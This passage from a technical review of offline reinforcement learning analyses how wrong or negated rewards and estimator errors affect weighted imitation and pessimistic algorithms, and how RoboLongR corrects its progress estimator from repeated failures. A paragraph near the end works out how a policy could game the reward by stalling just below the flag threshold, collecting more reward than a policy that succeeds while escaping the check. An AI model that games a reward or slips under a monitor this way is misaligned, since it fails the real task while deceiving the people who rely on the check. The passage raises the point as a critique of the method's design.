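The result depends mostly on the last condition, which requires the data to be so one-sided that even a policy chosen using the wrong reward does well. To estimate how far a dataset meets this condition, Li and colleagues train policies on the wrong rewards, run those policies and measure their true scores, so this check also needs new trials.

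If one expert always takes the best action, ε is zero whatever the reward, because a policy can stay within the data only by copying the expert. Such a dataset doesn't need filtering, though. The demonstrations people filter contain pauses, detours and failed attempts, so a robot can wait in front of a socket for as long as the slowest operator did and still stay within the data.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as a flaw in D4RL, because a benchmark where wrong rewards work can't show whether a learned reward is good, so it collected new datasets. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) found something similar when using patients' preferences to help train a policy for managing their blood sugar. Reversing preference labels did serious harm only when every label was reversed.

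Not every offline algorithm is this robust. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri (2025) turned positive rewards negative in part of the data and trained BRAC, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. BRAC's total reward fell below −1,000 on two of the four simulated robots.

### Constant and negated gains in weighted cloning

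Weighted cloning has no such pessimism. It copies actions one situation at a time, without accounting for where they lead. Li and colleagues point out that even a policy that copies only recorded actions can reach situations the data doesn't cover if some of the recordings were cut short. In their small grid-world example, plain cloning failed, while a pessimistic algorithm reached the goal with each of the three wrong rewards.

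If a progress estimator gives every chunk the same gain, the exponential weights are all equal and weighted imitation becomes plain cloning. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that advantage-weighted regression with zero rewards also reduces to cloning. On the hopper's medium data, it scored 964 with zero rewards and 1,152 with the true reward. In a maze where the recorded agent had wandered between random goals, replacing the true reward with zero lowered the score from 134.6 to 34.5, below the 44.8 of a random policy. So a useless reward does much more harm when the reward has to pick out the right behavior than when the data already shows it.

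The bounded weight behaves differently because it divides by the spread of the gains. If an estimator's gains differ only by tiny random errors, the formula still stretches those errors over the whole range from 0 to 1. Most weights then fall between 0.25 and 0.75, and this unevenness wastes about a fifth of the data.

Negating the gains does more harm. Suppose that in some situation 60% of the chunks make progress (a gain of 0.02), 30% stall, and 10% lose progress (a gain of −0.02). The table shows what an ideal learner would do under each rule, calculated with the weighted-policy formula from the first section.

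| Rule | Gains | Progress | Stall | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | not used | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Exponential weight, τ = 50 | correct | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| Exponential weight, τ = 50 | negated | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Bounded weight | correct | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Bounded weight | negated | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Keep only gains above 0 | correct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep only gains above 0 | negated | 0% | 0% | 100% |

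With the hard filter, the policy learns only setbacks. With the exponential weight, it still makes progress 28% of the time, because the largest weight is only 7.4 times the smallest. In general, wrong weights can't reduce the odds of an action by more than the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, but a rule that can give zero weight, like the hard filter, has no such limit.

The result also depends on how varied the recorded actions are. If every recorded action in a situation is good, even a policy trained with negated gains can only choose among good actions.

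### What happened to weighted imitation

The 2023 experiment already tests this, because IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation. The weights depend exponentially on the advantages its critic estimates. The table shows success rates averaged over the 15 Meta-World tasks. Plain cloning averaged 71%.

| Algorithm | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
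| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |

With zero rewards, IQL did about as well as cloning, as the theory predicts. With negated rewards, it did worse than cloning on 14 of the 15 tasks. The difference was especially large in peg insertion, the task closest to the precise assembly work in earlier sections. Cloning succeeded 58% of the time on that task, compared with 11% for IQL and 92% for ATAC, both with negated rewards.

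The same pattern appears in D4RL, though less cleanly. IQL with negated rewards scored lower than cloning on 10 of the 15 datasets. For the hopper and walker, part of the drop came from removing the falls, since IQL then often did badly even with the true reward. The HalfCheetah never falls, so its results are easier to interpret. On the mixed data, cloning scored 67.9, while IQL scored 94.8 with the true reward and 37.9 with the negated one. A policy cloned from the medium data alone scored 42.2, so IQL with the negated reward had apparently learned to copy the slower half of the mixture. On the expert data, which had no slower half, IQL with the negated reward still scored 89.3.

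The survival instinct gives little reason to expect progress weighting to tolerate wrong estimates, because it protected the algorithms that plan ahead pessimistically much better than the one that weights recorded actions. However, the negated reward is an extreme case. Real estimators are usually right about most of a recording, so their usefulness depends on whether their errors follow a pattern.

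### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a dataset contains 200 chunks that start with a jammed plug. In 80 of them, the operator pulls the plug back, which has a true gain of 0.02. In the other 120, the operator keeps pushing, which has a gain of 0. Now compare two faulty estimators:

- One has random errors. Each gain is too high or too low by 0.02, with equal odds and independently of the others.
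- The other has a systematic error. It confuses being close to the socket with being close to success, so every pull scores 0.02 too low and every push 0.02 too high.

Both estimators get every gain wrong by exactly 0.02, so they have the same mean squared error, but they train very different policies. The table shows how often an ideal learner would pull the plug back.

| Gains | Exponential weight, τ = 50 | Keep only gains above 0.01 |
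|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 100% |
| Random errors | 64% on average | 40% on average |
| Systematic error | 20% | 0% |

Without any weighting, the policy would pull 40% of the time. With exponential weighting, a random error multiplies a chunk's weight by 2.72 or 0.37, which averages 1.54 for both pulls and pushes. This common factor cancels out, leaving the correct pull rate of 64%. With 200 chunks, the policy's rate is typically within about 2.5 percentage points of that.

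The filter doesn't average errors in this way. It keeps half of the pulls and half of the pushes, which amounts to plain cloning with half the data. Random errors of this size therefore remove the filter's benefit but don't make the policy prefer the wrong action.

More data reduces only random errors. With 20,000 chunks instead of 200, the typical deviation would shrink from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25. The systematic error would still make the proportion 20%, and the policy would learn that wrong proportion more precisely.

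Even purely random errors can do serious harm in situations that are rare in the data. With only two pulls and three pushes, the exponential weights could give pulling a probability anywhere from 20% to 93%, depending on how the errors fall. Recoveries, the examples that matter most, are often this rare.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) supports the point about random errors. IQL held up much better than two leading algorithms, EDAC and MSG, when rewards were randomly corrupted. Experiments that varied parts of IQL suggested that this robustness came mostly from training its policy by supervised imitation. This fits the Meta-World results, because the negated rewards there were always wrong in the same direction.

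Labels that look random can also contain a systematic part. A random reward between 0 and 1 averages 0.5 per step, so it rewards taking longer. In Meta-World, successful recordings stop at the goal, while failed ones run for 500 steps and therefore receive more total reward. On peg insertion, IQL succeeded 61% of the time with zero rewards and only 34% with random ones.

Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri prove a related result for weighted cloning. In their method, a classifier compares each recording with a small set of trusted ones, and the result becomes the recording's weight, up to a cap C. Their limit on the error in the training loss has three parts:

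- an error from having finitely many recordings, which shrinks as the data grows
- an error from wrong weights, which is proportional to (1 + C)² times the classifier's average error
- a bias from cutting off weights that should have been larger than C or smaller than the minimum.

Extra recordings reduce the error from wrong weights only if they also improve the classifier. Lowering the weight cap C also reduces this error, since (1 + C)² is 121 for C = 10 but only 9 for the chosen value, C = 2. But if the cap is too low, good recordings can't be weighted heavily enough.

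### RoboLongR: correcting the estimator from failures

Letting a robot act can expose a systematic error in the progress estimator, because the error leads to attempts that score well but fail. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses such failures to retrain the estimator.

The standard example is a robot that should put an object in a drawer but closes the drawer without putting anything in it. The final image looks much like that of a success. To catch this, RoboLongR's estimator has a memory of what happened earlier in the attempt. It also trains on demonstrations with two segments swapped, where the correct score is zero from the first misplaced segment onward.

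The policy starts with plain cloning on 20 demonstrations per task, then practices with the estimated progress as its reward at every step. The correction works as follows:

1. After each attempt, a program checks whether the attempt failed even though its estimated progress had exceeded 0.65 at some point. If so, it flags the attempt.
2. If three attempts in a row at the same task get a flag, the program collects them. Any attempt without a flag resets the count.
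3. The estimator takes one small training step that pushes its scores for all three attempts, from the first frame to the last, toward zero.
4. The policy's next round of practice uses the corrected estimator.

On 18 long simulated tasks, the average success rate was 7.8% after cloning, 31.8% after practice with the full method, and 28.4% after practice without the correction. The correction added 3.4 percentage points, about a seventh of the total improvement. If this comparison used as many trials as the main one (2,700 per method), the gain is about 2.7 times its standard error, though each method had only three training runs per task. Removing the swapped segments lowered the success rate by 7.5 points, more than twice as much as removing the correction.

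The correction also didn't make up for a weaker estimator. Chen and colleagues applied it to a version that learned to predict the task's stage instead of learning from swapped segments. That version reached 20.1%, less than the 22.6% reached by a policy that practiced with ReWiND's estimator and no correction.

The check best catches mistakes the policy makes repeatedly, like closing the empty drawer. If 80% of attempts fail with a high score, three such failures in a row take about 5 attempts on average. At 30%, they take about 51 attempts, and at 10% about 1,100. The real-robot experiments allowed only 120 attempts per task, so an occasional error would probably never trigger a correction.

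Even when the correction is triggered, it can't locate the mistake, so the score for correctly opening the drawer falls along with the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can suppress real progress and make the rewards drift. The check also misses every scoring error in a successful attempt, such as a low score for a necessary regrasp.

Stalling just below the threshold also avoids a flag. At each step, the policy's reward is the estimated progress, discounted by 1% per step, with no bonus for finishing. A robot that stays at 0.60 for all 500 steps of an attempt fails but collects a total of about 60. A robot that finishes in 100 steps collects only about 16 if its score rises as the square of elapsed time, as in the estimator's first training labels.

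None of this is possible with a fixed set of successful demonstrations, because the check needs failures. RECAP's rounds of practice also rely on people's judgments of new attempts, but refitting its value function can raise or lower its estimates. RoboLongR's correction only lowers scores, so it can't raise the score of a useful action that the estimator underrates.
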